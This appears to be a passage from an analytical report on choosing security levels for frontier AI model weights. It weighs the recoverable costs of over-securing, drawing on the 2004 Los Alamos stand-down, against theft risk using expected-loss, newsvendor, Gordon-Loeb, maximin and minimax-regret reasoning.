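Suppose a developer trains a model under controls meant to stop state hackers, and tests then show that the model has only ordinary capabilities. The company lifts the controls, and its researchers stop waiting for approvals the same day. But they still haven't run the experiments that the controls prevented, and colleagues who resigned over the restrictions may be working for a competitor.

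A cost is recoverable in a weak sense if it stops when the developer removes the controls, and in a stronger sense if the developer can also make up what it has already lost. The asymmetry claim is much easier to defend in the weak sense. The table sorts the main costs by what happens once a developer decides that it has over-secured a model.

| Cost | What happens when the developer relaxes security | Evidence of recovery |
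|---|---|---|
| Delays | They stop, and teams may catch up on lost work | Good that they stop, fair that teams catch up |
| Buildings and hardware | The money is gone, but the next model can use them | Plausible but untested |
| The controls themselves | They go only if somebody removes them | Mixed |
| Staff who left | They may not return | Weak |
| A lead over rivals | The developer has to win it back | Weak, especially if AI speeds up AI research |

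### Delays, money and buildings

Once researchers no longer need two signatures to run an experiment, they immediately stop losing time to approvals. A team's slack determines whether it can also make up the months it has already lost. It can work longer hours or drop its least promising projects, but both options have drawbacks.

Money spent on shielded rooms can't be recovered, but the rooms can house the next model, which may turn out to be dangerous. The shielding lasts about as long as the building. Chips with built-in protection go out of date within a few years, like other chips, but can do ordinary work until then. Staff vetting lasts the shortest time because the company has to keep repeating it. These are inferences from the nature of the equipment, because no leading developer appears to have reached SL4, let alone built for SL5 and then stepped down.

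A 2004 stoppage at an American nuclear weapons laboratory is a better test of whether an organisation can make up lost time. The director halted nearly all the laboratory's work, partly because two computer disks were missing, and government auditors later examined what the stoppage had cost and how much of the lost work the laboratory had recovered.

### The Los Alamos stand-down

Los Alamos National Laboratory, in New Mexico, helps keep the American nuclear arsenal reliable without test explosions. In 2004 the University of California ran it under contract to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy. On 7 July that year, staff reported that two classified disks were missing. A week later a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection.

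The fullest account of what followed is *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress. Laboratory officials told the auditors that in both incidents employees had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what had happened. On 16 July the director, Pete Nanos, suspended all work he had not designated critical.

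Managers then sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities and ranked them by hazard. The 341 low-risk activities, such as administration and unclassified computing, all had permission to resume by 18 August. The 25 moderately hazardous ones had it by mid-December. The remaining 18, which included work with nuclear materials and classified disks, took longest, and the stand-down did not officially end until 27 May 2005.

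The disks had never existed. The laboratory's records contained inventory numbers for them, and the employees responsible falsified the records to hide the mistake. Reports of this, citing an FBI investigation, were circulating by mid-August 2004, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004). NNSA confirmed the reports on 28 January 2005.

Work did not fully restart when the reports appeared, because the disks were not the only reason for the stand-down. The laboratory had recorded 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in the year before the stand-down, up from 81 in fiscal year 2002. Reviewers also found 430 problems that they wanted fixed before work resumed and another 3,047 that could wait. Not all of the stand-down was therefore excess security. NNSA's local manager judged its length reasonable, though he had himself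 approved the restart of all the more hazardous work.

### What the halt cost

The laboratory estimated that the stand-down cost $121 million, while NNSA estimated $370 million. GAO concluded that neither figure was accurate and that nobody could now calculate the true cost, because the laboratory had not recorded how much time its staff spent on the stand-down.

The two estimates differ mainly in how they treat units that had partly resumed work. GAO gives the example of a unit with labour costs of $10,000 a day that spends 40 per cent of its time on low-risk work, 50 per cent on moderate-risk work and 10 per cent on high-risk work. Once all but the high-risk work had resumed, the laboratory would count $1,000 a day as the cost of the stand-down, while NNSA would count the full $10,000 until the last activity restarted. NNSA also included management and other support costs, and it described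 its total as an upper bound. Later accounts sometimes omit that qualification. For example, *Structure, not scientists to blame for Los Alamos failings* (2011), a press summary of an article by the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, simply gives the cost as $370 million.

The estimates equal roughly 6 and 19 per cent of annual operating costs, which were about $2 billion. Most of this was pay and overheads that the government would have covered anyway, so a spokesman could say, in Physics Today's *LANL Resumes Work, Morale Stays Low*, that the focus on safety and security had cost nothing "above normal operating costs". The government lost much of the work it was paying for, but not all of it, since some scientists used the time to write papers or clear a backlog of safer projects. But neither estimate includes the later cost of fixing the 3,047 remaining problems or of any further delays.

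A narrower halt was much cheaper. On 23 July 2004 the Department of Energy ordered its other sites to stop using classified disks and drives until each site had counted them and confirmed they were safe. Almost all the sites resumed within six weeks. The sites reported costs totaling $13.2 million, though GAO could not verify the figures.

### How much work the laboratory made up

Managers at the laboratory and NNSA said that almost all the delayed programmes had recovered by the end of September 2005, four months after the stand-down ended. They had an interest in saying so, but GAO also checked schedules with the Department of Defense, the laboratory's largest customer. Only one major delivery date in the nuclear weapons programme had moved: an X-ray facility for studying mock weapons would open six months late.

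The managers kept the other dates partly by using up their margin for error. They cancelled some less important tests, narrowed design options and left scientists less time to analyse results. Staff who ran weapons simulations consistently worked overtime. One programme's plan required the laboratory to make twelve months' worth of plutonium weapon cores in ten. If a test had gone wrong, there would have been little time to repeat it. The results available by late 2005 matched predictions, so the riskier schedule seemed to be working.

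Other losses were permanent. The laboratory cancelled a training course for international nuclear inspectors, and some inspectors went into the field without it. Visiting researchers lost at least 135 days of work on the laboratory's high-strength magnets. NASA had expected 36 new plutonium heaters for a mission to Pluto, but the laboratory cut the number to 23, and NASA made up the difference with older, weaker ones. NNSA estimated that delays to a plant for dismantling weapon cores cost $14 million.

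The work that recovered mostly had flexible intermediate deadlines, while much of what the laboratory lost for good was tied to a date or to people who could not wait. An AI company has both kinds of work. It can usually run a postponed experiment later, but if a competitor releases a product during the delay, the company can't regain the chance to be first.

Los Alamos could probably recover more easily than an AI developer could. The government kept paying its staff, and no rival laboratory was trying to take its customers. Brundage also argues that AI research may depend more on conversation and open access than maintaining a "decades-old nuclear weapon system" does. However, stopping all work is far harsher than making researchers wait for approval, so the initial loss at a developer should be smaller. The case is fair evidence that an organisation can catch up after a disruption of several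 months, but it provides little evidence about a company that has worked somewhat more slowly for years.

### Why controls may outlast their purpose

Some costs of excess security stop when a developer relaxes its controls, but somebody has to decide to relax them. A security chief who removes a rule gets little credit for the hours that other teams save, but may be blamed if a theft follows. Keeping the rule is therefore safer for the chief, even when it is worse for the company.

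The harm from this reluctance is easy to underestimate. If an unnecessary control has a one in ten chance of being removed each month, it will last another ten months on average. The developer bears the burden of the control for those months as well as for the period before it knew what the model could do.

The Department of Energy's experience offers evidence on both sides. The department tightened security across its laboratories after two scandals at Los Alamos in 1999 and 2000, and applied many of the measures even to laboratories that did no classified work. John Hamre, who led a commission on the subject, describes the result in *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. The commission reported in May 2002 that the department's policies still risked compromising both its science and its security. Scientists thought that security staff cared more about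 demonstrating compliance than about protecting secrets. Hamre wanted the department to guard a few sensitive "islands" well instead of applying rules everywhere.

After the 2004 stand-down, managers eased at least one control quickly. The laboratory had moved its classified disks into 20 central libraries, whose staff had to count them every day. The last library reopened on 27 January 2005, and in February NNSA allowed weekly counts instead, though even this minor change needed the approval of the agency's head.

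The halt at the department's other sites ended within weeks because the order allowed each site to restart once it had accounted for its disks and drives. An AI developer could likewise specify in advance which test results would end a control, or give the control an expiry date. This would shift the burden of making the case from those who want to remove the control to those who want to keep it.

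Excess security also puts pressure on companies that government departments mostly don't face, which is one reason government secrecy is a poor guide here. Researchers complain, product teams miss deadlines and competitors gain ground. Under that much pressure, the greater danger may be that managers drop controls too early.

### Whether scientists leave

As an extreme case, Brundage imagines a security measure so irritating that a company's researchers "all leave to join a competitor down the street". The evidence from Los Alamos suggests that large departures are hard to attribute to security alone.

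The 2004 halt clearly damaged morale. The laboratory suspended or fired more than a dozen employees, and Nanos had publicly called its staff "cowboys and buttheads". In Physics Today's *Missing Magazines Highlight Staff Distrust of Los Alamos Management* (2005), the physicist Brad Holian says he decided to retire after concluding that the laboratory's real safety record did not match the director's reasons for the shutdown. Larry Creamer, an engineer with 28 years' service, retired at once because he had heard rumours about his pension.

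Retirements did rise. By mid-2005, 178 employees had declared their retirement that fiscal year and another 298 retirements were pending, according to the Daily Nexus, a University of California student newspaper. The total could be up to 90 per cent higher than the year before, rising from 3.1 per cent of the workforce to nearly 6 per cent. But the laboratory's spokesman attributed the rise to uncertainty over who would win the next contract to run the laboratory and whether the winner would keep the university's pension terms. The government had announced the competition for that contract in 2003, before the stand-down. Age probably played a part too. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2005) found that about 37 per cent of workers with critical skills at the country's eight nuclear weapons facilities were at or near retirement age.

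The feared exodus does not seem to have happened. Physics Today's *No brain drain seen at Los Alamos lab* (2006) cites a newspaper report that about 95 per cent of employees had responded to job offers from the new management. Some may have declined, but the figure makes mass departures seem unlikely.

The earlier crackdown had a more selective effect. It began in 1999, amid suspicions that Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-American scientist at Los Alamos, had given nuclear secrets to China. Prosecutors later charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets, and he spent nine months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count. In 2000 two hard drives with nuclear weapons data went missing for weeks before turning up behind a photocopier. That September a laboratory spokesman, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat*, said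 that there were as many applicants as before and that they were just as good. But more of them were turning down offers, and the number of Asians and Asian-Americans accepting the most prestigious posts had almost "dried up".

Overall staff numbers can hide a loss like this. It is also the loss AI developers have most reason to fear, since many of their key researchers are not American citizens and staff of Asian descent have reportedly been uneasy about OpenAI's security push. In 2000, however, the cause may have been Lee's treatment more than the new rules. *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (Baker and Hamilton, 2000), an official review of the hard-drive incident, found a "devastating effect" on morale and productivity, but blamed a combination of the Lee affair, the missing drives and a recent fire.

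Computer scientists were leaving Los Alamos at the same time, in what the Monitor called "a real exodus", because private companies paid better. AI researchers are more like these computer scientists than like weapons physicists, who have few other places to do their work. A researcher at an AI company can often find similar work with fewer restrictions in the same city.

There is therefore good evidence that harsh or clumsy security damages morale, weaker evidence that it drives many people out, and even weaker evidence that they come back, because none of these accounts covers what happened to those who left. A developer can hire replacements, but they need time to learn the work. Trust may also be slow to recover. Hamre's commission found it still broken two years after the first crackdown. Gusterson considered morale at Los Alamos in 2011 the worst in the lab's history, and scientific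 publications had fallen sharply. However, he mainly blamed politicians and the company that had taken over management, not any security rule still in force.

### Losing the lead

A developer whose security controls make it work more slowly than its rivals falls behind them, and lifting the controls only stops the gap from growing. To catch up, it has to work faster than they do or wait for them to suffer setbacks.

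The leading companies are only months apart, so in ordinary competition a developer can lose its lead in a few bad months but may well be able to regain it with its next model.

A delay matters more if AI greatly speeds up AI research. Suppose two companies are level and a model's ability, on some scale, doubles every twelve months. If one company loses six weeks, the other will be about 9 per cent ahead. If ability doubles every three months instead, the same delay will put the other company about 41 per cent ahead.

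This doesn't yet make the loss permanent, since the slower company still reaches every milestone six weeks after its rival. The delay grows only if the leader uses its advantage to secure something the follower cannot get, such as most of the available chips, the best researchers or a government contract. The leader might also use a much better model to improve its research in ways nobody else can copy.

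There is little evidence that leads have begun to grow in this way. The AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models were fewer months behind the leading models in hacking ability in mid-2026 than in 2025. But the gap in ability could have widened even as the lag in months shrank, and distillation may have helped some of the open-weight models keep up.

Supporters of lighter security can argue that a careful developer's precautions may protect no one if they let a careless rival build the first dangerous model, because thieves can steal that one instead. Brundage calls the costs of some extreme measures "potentially infinite", because those measures could destroy the advantage they are meant to protect. Baker and Hamilton similarly thought that perfect security at Los Alamos would be useless if the laboratory no longer produced anything worth protecting.

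The difficulty with this argument is that every company can make it about the others. It also assumes that a fast developer keeps its lead. A modest slowdown reduces that lead gradually, but a rival that steals the weights of the developer's newest model may eliminate it at once. The rival doesn't acquire the developer's staff or computing power, so the developer could pull ahead again with its next model. But if the developer never noticed the theft, the rival may steal that model too.

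The case for lighter controls therefore depends largely on who the rival is. It is reasonably strong if the rival would not steal the weights, because strong security then reduces the developer's lead without protecting any of it. It is much weaker if the rival is a state, or a company with a state's help, that would steal the weights if it could, because that rival also benefits from every month the developer saves by leaving them exposed. An American company may face both kinds of rival at once. Losing first place to an equally careful competitor would hurt its shareholders but give the public little reason for concern.

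How long the excess security lasts matters as much as how strict it is. A developer whose controls slow its work by 10 per cent loses nine days if it removes them after three months, and it could plausibly make up that time. If it leaves them in place for two years, it loses about ten weeks, or most of a three-month lead.

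## Choosing by expected loss

Ten weeks of lost work and a small chance that a dangerous model is stolen are hard to compare directly. RAND's security levels don't specify which attackers a developer should defend against, and RAND calls its later scale, for protecting the research insights behind AI models, "intentionally descriptive rather than prescriptive". To choose a level, a developer has to measure delay, money and theft in the same unit. The standard method in economics is to calculate the expected loss by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding up the results.

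### The rule and a worked example

For each security level, the developer estimates what the level costs (C), including the value of lost time, and how likely a thief is to get the weights anyway (q). It also needs the loss from a theft (L). That loss depends on what the model can do, so the developer takes the average over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. The usual notation for this average is E[L]. The expected total cost of a level is C + q × E[L], and a developer at level i should move up to level j if

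(q_i − q_j) × E[L] > C_j − C_i

The left side is the expected loss that the higher level prevents. The right side is the extra cost of having it.

The rule accounts for irreversibility only through the sizes of L and C. L is larger because a theft is permanent, and C is smaller because a developer can recover some costs of excess security. Any value in keeping a choice open until better information arrives must be calculated separately.

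The figures in the table below are invented, and each unit might stand for $100 million. Stealing an ordinary model does 5 units of harm, and stealing a dangerous one does 200.

| Security level | Cost of security | Chance of theft | Total cost if the model is ordinary | Total cost if the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 100 |
| Middle | 2 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 62 |
| High | 10 | 0.05 | 10.25 | 20 |

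For a dangerous model at the middle level, for example, the total is 2 + 0.3 × 200, or 62. A developer would choose the low level if it knew the model was ordinary and the high level if it knew the model was dangerous.

A developer that doesn't know whether its model is dangerous needs the probability, p, that it is. The average loss from a theft is then 5 + 195p. Moving from low to middle security costs 2 and cuts the chance of theft by 0.2, so it is worthwhile if the average loss exceeds 10, which happens when p is above 2.6 per cent. Moving from middle to high costs 8 more and cuts the chance of theft by another 0.25, so it is worthwhile if the average loss exceeds 32, which happens when p is above 13.8 per cent.

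The high level can therefore be the right choice for a model that is probably ordinary. If a hundred developers each faced a 20 per cent chance that their model was dangerous and all chose the high level, about eighty would later find that their model had needed less security, even though they had chosen reasonably given what they knew.

The result also depends on which options the developer considers. If it could choose only between low and high security, it should choose high once the chance of danger passed 8.8 per cent. Adding the middle level raises that threshold to 13.8 per cent. A less burdensome intermediate option, such as Brundage's proposal to concentrate on the weights, could also raise the threshold for the most burdensome controls.

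### Paying for the risk a level removes

A large possible loss doesn't by itself justify an expensive security level. The level also has to make theft much less likely.

Suppose the high level in the example still costs 10 but reduces the chance of theft only to 0.25, because state hackers usually get through. It now lowers the chance of theft by 0.05 compared with the middle level, instead of 0.25. The developer should choose it only if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 79 per cent. If the high level reduces the chance of theft only to 0.28, it isn't worth the extra cost even for a model that is certainly dangerous, since it would prevent an expected loss of 4 at an extra cost of 8.

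RAND's experts disagree about how much risk stronger security would remove. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every category of attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a significant hurdle to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Both opinions count against paying for SL5. If SL3 already stops everyone, little risk is left to remove, and if nothing can stop the most capable states, SL5 can't remove the risk they pose. The case for SL5 depends on the view in between, that these states would probably defeat SL3 but probably fail against something much stronger. SL4 is easier to justify, because even a developer that can't stop a state's highest-priority operations may be able to stop its routine ones.

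Brundage uses the half-joking term "security doomer" for someone who thinks protecting AI systems from sophisticated state attackers is impossible, or would slow research too much to be worth it. He disagrees with this view but calls it reasonable because an attacker needs to succeed only once and some states will spend heavily on a single target. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, reportedly cost around a billion dollars.

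An incomplete security programme may also reduce risk very little. RAND warns that extra protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for gaps in protection against another. If a developer blocks every digital route to the weights but does little to guard against bribery, a determined thief can bribe an employee.

### Choosing among many levels

Real models don't divide into ordinary and dangerous, and the developer may have to choose among four or five security levels. A well-known problem about ordering stock gives a simple rule for this case. A newspaper seller has to buy the day's copies before knowing how many people will want one. The seller loses money on unsold copies and misses sales if the copies run out.

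MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newsvendor Inventory Problem*, a set of teaching notes, applies the rule to a shop that orders dated Christmas ornaments in July. Each ornament costs the shop $55 and sells for $80 before Christmas or $40 afterwards. The shop therefore loses $15 on each ornament left over after Christmas and misses $25 of profit for each one it is short. It estimates a 55 per cent chance of selling at least seven ornaments and a 25 per cent chance of selling at least eight. Ordering a seventh adds 0.55 × $25 − 0.45 × $15, or $7, to the expected profit. Ordering an eighth would reduce the expected profit by $5, so the shop should order seven.

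For a developer, the size of the order becomes the security level, and demand becomes the level that the model turns out to require. Let Cu be the cost of each level by which the developer falls short, and Co the cost of each level by which it overshoots. It should choose the lowest level S for which

P(required level ≤ S) ≥ Cu / (Cu + Co)

Reveliotis's *Optimal order sizing for the newsvendor model with discrete demand* proves the rule for quantities that come in separate steps, as security levels do. Moving up one level costs Co if the current level was enough and saves Cu if it was not. The developer should therefore keep moving up while the probability that its current level is enough is below Cu / (Cu + Co).

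Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its next model will require SL2, a 30 per cent chance that it will require SL3, a 20 per cent chance for SL4 and a 10 per cent chance for SL5. SL2 then has a 40 per cent chance of being enough, SL3 70 per cent, SL4 90 per cent and SL5 100 per cent.

| Cost of falling short compared with overshooting | Cu / (Cu + Co) | Level to choose |
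|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.5 | SL3 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.8 | SL4 |
| 19 to 1 | 0.95 | SL5 |

At a cost ratio of 19 to 1, the developer should choose SL5 even though it is 90 per cent sure that a lower level would be enough. But it doesn't have to know the ratio precisely. With these probabilities, any ratio between about 2.3 to 1 and 9 to 1 leads to SL4, so two people whose estimates of the ratio differ by a factor of three may still choose the same level.

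This is the expected-loss rule in another form. In the three-level example, if the model is dangerous, the loss is 42 higher at the middle level than at the high one (62 − 20). If the model is ordinary, the loss is 6.75 higher at the high level than at the middle one (10.25 − 3.5). Dividing 6.75 by the sum of the two differences gives 13.8 per cent, the same threshold as before.

The newsvendor rule assumes that every step costs the same, which is unlikely on RAND's scale because RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If overshooting from SL4 to SL5 costs three times as much as overshooting by any other step, a developer with a ratio of 19 to 1 should stop at SL4. The rule can also lead to a level that nobody can achieve. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

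### How much depends on guesses

A developer can estimate C from its own budgets and schedules, though not very well. It has much less evidence for estimating q and L.

The chance of theft depends on how often thieves try as well as on how good the defences are. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give thieves a 40 per cent chance of getting the weights. According to RAND, each of the leading states can mount more than 100 operations a year of the kind that SL4 should stop. Nobody outside those governments knows how many of these operations they would direct at one AI company.

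Estimates of q also go out of date quickly. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and confirmation that an attacker can exploit it shrank from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. Better attack tools can make the high level either more or less worthwhile. If they raise the chance of theft in the example to 0.4 at the middle level and 0.1 at the high level, the high level removes more risk than before and becomes worthwhile at an 11 per cent chance of danger instead of 13.8 per cent. If they raise the chances to 0.5 and 0.3, the high level removes less risk than before, and the threshold rises to 18 per cent.

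Thieves are also likely to try harder to steal a dangerous model, which the simple formula leaves out. Suppose the chance of theft at the low security level is 0.2 for an ordinary model and 0.8 for a dangerous one, and the chance that the model is dangerous is 10 per cent. Multiplying the average chance of theft by the average loss gives an expected loss of 6.4. Calculating the loss for each case separately, weighted by its probability, and adding the two gives 16.9. A developer that uses the averages would underestimate its expected loss by more than half.

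The loss from a theft is harder still to estimate, because the worst outcomes are extremely harmful and very unlikely. People might call a chance "very unlikely" whether it is 0.005 per cent or 0.5 per cent, but the difference can change which level of security is best. Suppose the developer is sure that its model is ordinary except for a tiny chance that a theft leads to a catastrophe with a loss of 20,000 units. If it puts that chance at 0.005 per cent, the average loss from a theft is about 6, which favours the low level. At 0.05 per cent the average loss is about 15, which favours the middle level, and at 0.5 per cent it is about 105, which favours the high level.

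Past cases offer little help in choosing between them. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study of how American industries enforce security standards, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) point out that AI, unlike nuclear energy and electric power, has little precedent for a private company's security lapse causing serious harm to society. They conclude that policy may depend on how dangerous policymakers think AI is.

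The calculation is still useful when the inputs are this rough, because it shows which disagreements would change the choice. If every plausible estimate of the chance of danger is above 14 per cent, the developer in the first example can choose the high level without settling on a number. If the estimates run from 2 to 20 per cent, any of the three levels could be the best choice, and the developer has to find better evidence or use a rule that doesn't rely on probabilities.

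### The 37 per cent limit

Economists have tried to find a general limit on how much security is worth buying. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, modelled a company that protects a set of information, such as a customer list. The company's initial expected loss is the probability of an attack times the probability that the attack succeeds times the damage. Spending on security makes an attack less likely to succeed, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The company should stop spending when another dollar would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar.

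In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, a company has an expected loss of $400,000, and spending $100,000 on security halves it. The spending and the remaining expected loss then total $300,000. If the company spent $200,000, the total would rise to about $333,000. The best amount to spend in this example is $100,000, or 25 per cent of the original expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of curves relating spending to risk, the best amount never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37 per cent.

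The limit applies to the expected loss, which may be far below the value of what the company is protecting. If a theft would cost $10 billion, the chance of an attack is 10 per cent, and half of attacks succeed, the expected loss is $500 million and the company should spend no more than about $184 million.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit held for every curve that met their general conditions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it does not by constructing curves on which a company should spend up to half its expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition about the curve's smoothness, he got the figure arbitrarily close to 100 per cent.

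His examples work because enough spending can nearly or completely eliminate the risk. If $95 million buys full protection against an expected loss of $100 million, and each dollar removes the same amount of risk, then each dollar prevents about $1.05 of loss. The company should therefore spend the whole $95 million.

According to a later paper, *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), the 37 per cent limit does hold whenever the curve is "log-convex". This means that each extra dollar removes at most the same percentage of the remaining risk as the dollar before it.

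Weight security may well fail this condition. If a thief can use either of two routes, closing the first may achieve little, while closing the second as well may remove most of the remaining risk. Strong security also has to be bought in large pieces, such as a shielded building, whereas Gordon and Loeb assumed that a company could always spend slightly more or slightly less. The three-level example exceeds the limit for this reason. At a 15 per cent chance of danger, the expected loss under low security is about 17, and the cheapest choice is the high level, which costs 10, or 58 per cent of that loss.

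Gordon and Loeb also held the probability of an attack fixed, although strong defences may deter some thieves. More importantly for dangerous models, they excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets from their analysis. Their company is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average result, so it would be indifferent between a certain gain of $50,000 and an even chance of winning $200,000 or losing $100,000. Gordon and Loeb thought risk neutrality unrealistic for an immense loss, which most decision makers would pay extra to avoid. The 37 per cent figure may be a reasonable starting point for a company guarding the commercial value of an ordinary model, but it is not a reason to limit security on a model whose theft could cause a disaster.

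### Whose loss counts

A company and the public can apply the same rule to the same model and reach different answers, because most of the harm from misuse falls on people outside the company. In the worked example, suppose the company bears all 5 units of the loss from an ordinary model but only 20 of the 200 units from a dangerous one. The table gives the totals for a model that everyone knows is dangerous.

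| Security level | Total cost to the company | Total cost to everyone, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 100 |
| Middle | 8 | 62 |
| High | 11 | 20 |

The company would choose the middle level, which would leave it 3 units better off than the high level but everyone together 42 units worse off. If the company didn't know whether its model was dangerous, it would stay at the low level until the chance of danger reached 33 per cent, and it would never choose the high level, however great that chance was.

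The White House Council of Economic Advisers warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that private companies may rationally spend too little on cybersecurity because of externalities, the harms that fall on outsiders. Nevo gives the example of a foreign adversary that plants a hidden way into an AI system for use in a future war. The intrusion doesn't affect the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to look for it. A company also can't lose more than it owns, however much damage a theft does to others.

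However, Mitch and colleagues set out the argument that AI companies already have good reasons to protect their intellectual property and reputations, and have the money and expertise to do it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* adds that many employees care about catastrophic risks, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which lets their directors consider the public as well as shareholders.

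Whether these reasons are strong enough depends on how uncertain the danger is. If the company in the example knew that its model was dangerous, it would choose the high level once its own loss from a theft exceeded 32 of the 200 units, and serious damage to its reputation might cause a loss that large. But if the chance of danger were only 15 per cent, its own loss would have to exceed 185 units. Reputation and partial liability may therefore work fairly well for a model with known dangers but badly for an untested one, and the developer has to set its default before the model has been tested.

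Companies may also overestimate what security costs the public. When security controls slow a developer down and it loses customers to a rival, it counts all of that business as a loss, but the customers still get a model and the rival gains the income. If lost business of this kind makes up 5 of the 10 units that the high level costs, the cost to the public is only 5. The public should then want the high level once the chance of danger passes 3.6 per cent, instead of 13.8 per cent.

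In one respect, though, a company may gain more from security than the public does, because the thieves it stops can turn to a rival. If four out of five thieves stopped by the high level moved on to an equally capable developer, the public would get only a fifth of the protection that the first developer paid for. Common security standards would reduce this problem by leaving thieves fewer easy targets. But Mitch and colleagues caution that overly strict standards could shut out smaller companies and favor foreign competitors that don't have to follow them.

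## Choosing by the worst case or by regret

If a developer's estimates of the chance of danger vary too widely for expected loss to determine the best option, the developer can use either of two well-known rules that need no probabilities. Under maximin, it chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, it chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between an option's loss and the loss the best option would have produced in the same situation.

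### When probabilities are too poor to use

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, from uncertainty, where they can't. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein writes that probabilities may be missing because an event is new, the parts of a system interact unpredictably, or too many factors affect the result. A frontier model in training fits this description fairly well, because nobody has trained that model before and the harm from a theft depends on how thieves, buyers and defenders react to one another. Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10 per cent or 60 per cent.

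Complete ignorance is rare, though. More often people face what Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty, in which they know a range for the probability but not where in the range it lies. The range may be enough to make a decision. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, a government can adopt it without knowing more. A developer needs another rule only if its range includes a threshold at which the best security level changes.

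The developer could instead treat every possibility as equally likely, but Sunstein considers this arbitrary. The probabilities also depend on how the developer lists the possibilities. Listing only "ordinary" and "dangerous" makes the chance of danger 50 per cent, but splitting "dangerous" into "dangerous for hacking" and "dangerous for biology" raises it to 67 per cent.

Some economists deny that we ever lack probabilities. Milton Friedman thought we could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices reveal one. On this view, a developer that rejects the high level in the example acts as if the chance of danger were below 13.8 per cent. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, yet the dogs can still face real uncertainty. A probability inferred from a developer's choice may be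 a poor guide to what the developer should do.

### Maximin and the ladder

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the rule behind maximin. Savage (1972) recalls in *Foundations of Statistics* that Wald never gave an argument for it and said only that it might appeal to some people.

Maximin selects the security level whose highest total cost is lowest. In the cost table, the highest total costs are 100 for low security, 62 for middle and 20 for high, so the developer chooses high. All three figures come from the column for a dangerous model, because every level costs more if the model is dangerous. The developer would therefore make the same choice if it were certain that the model is dangerous.

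Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe this narrow focus on the worst situation as a central objection to the rule. One defence of maximin derives it from axioms, the approach Milnor (1951) used in *Games Against Nature* to compare several decision rules. But Puppe and Schlag show that the derivation works only if the possible results in different situations overlap. In the cost table they don't, since even the lowest cost for a dangerous model (20) exceeds the highest for an ordinary model (10.25). Ignoring the dangerous model altogether would then be consistent with the same axioms.

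Savage rejected maximin because it can make evidence useless. He imagined someone with a ladder that may be defective. Replacing the ladder loses 1 unit, while using it loses 10 if it is defective and gains 1 if it is sound. Under maximin the owner throws the ladder away, however many tests suggest that it is sound, because some chance of a fall remains.

A developer that followed maximin would have the same trouble with safety tests. Suppose a free, immediate test passes every ordinary model but also passes 5 per cent of dangerous ones. The developer could use the middle level for any model that passes and the high level for any that fails. This plan reduces the total cost from 10.25 to 3.5 if the model is ordinary, but raises the average cost from 20 to 22.1 if it is dangerous. Under maximin, the developer would reject the plan because 22.1 is worse than 20.

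Maximin is a problem for the asymmetry claim, which relies on developers relaxing their controls once tests show that a model is ordinary. A developer that applied maximin strictly would keep the controls until a test ruled out danger almost completely, so it would keep paying for excess security.

### Minimax regret

Savage developed the version of the rule that uses regret, which he preferred to call "loss". He thought "regret" was too emotional and wrongly suggested that people always find out how much they lost by their choice.

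In the worked example, low security has the lowest cost for an ordinary model, at 2.5, and high security has the lowest cost for a dangerous model, at 20. The regret for each security level is its cost minus the lowest cost in the same column.

| Security level | Worst cost | Regret if the model is ordinary | Regret if the model is dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
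| Middle | 62 | 1 | 42 | 42 |
| High | 20 | 7.75 | 0 | 7.75 |

Minimax regret selects the high level, as maximin does. But under minimax regret the developer could act on the imperfect test, because using the middle level for models that pass reduces the largest regret from 7.75 to 2.1.

The two rules lead to different choices if strong security costs much more. Suppose the high level of security costs 45 units instead of 10 and still leaves a 5 per cent chance of theft. Its total cost is then 45.25 for an ordinary model and 55 for a dangerous one.

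| Security level | Worst cost | Regret if the model is ordinary | Regret if the model is dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Middle | 62 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| High | 55 | 42.75 | 0 | 42.75 |

Maximin still picks the high level, because its worst-case cost, 55, is the lowest. Minimax regret now picks the middle level. Compared with the middle level, high security saves 7 units if the model is dangerous but wastes nearly 42 if it is ordinary. Maximin does not count this waste.

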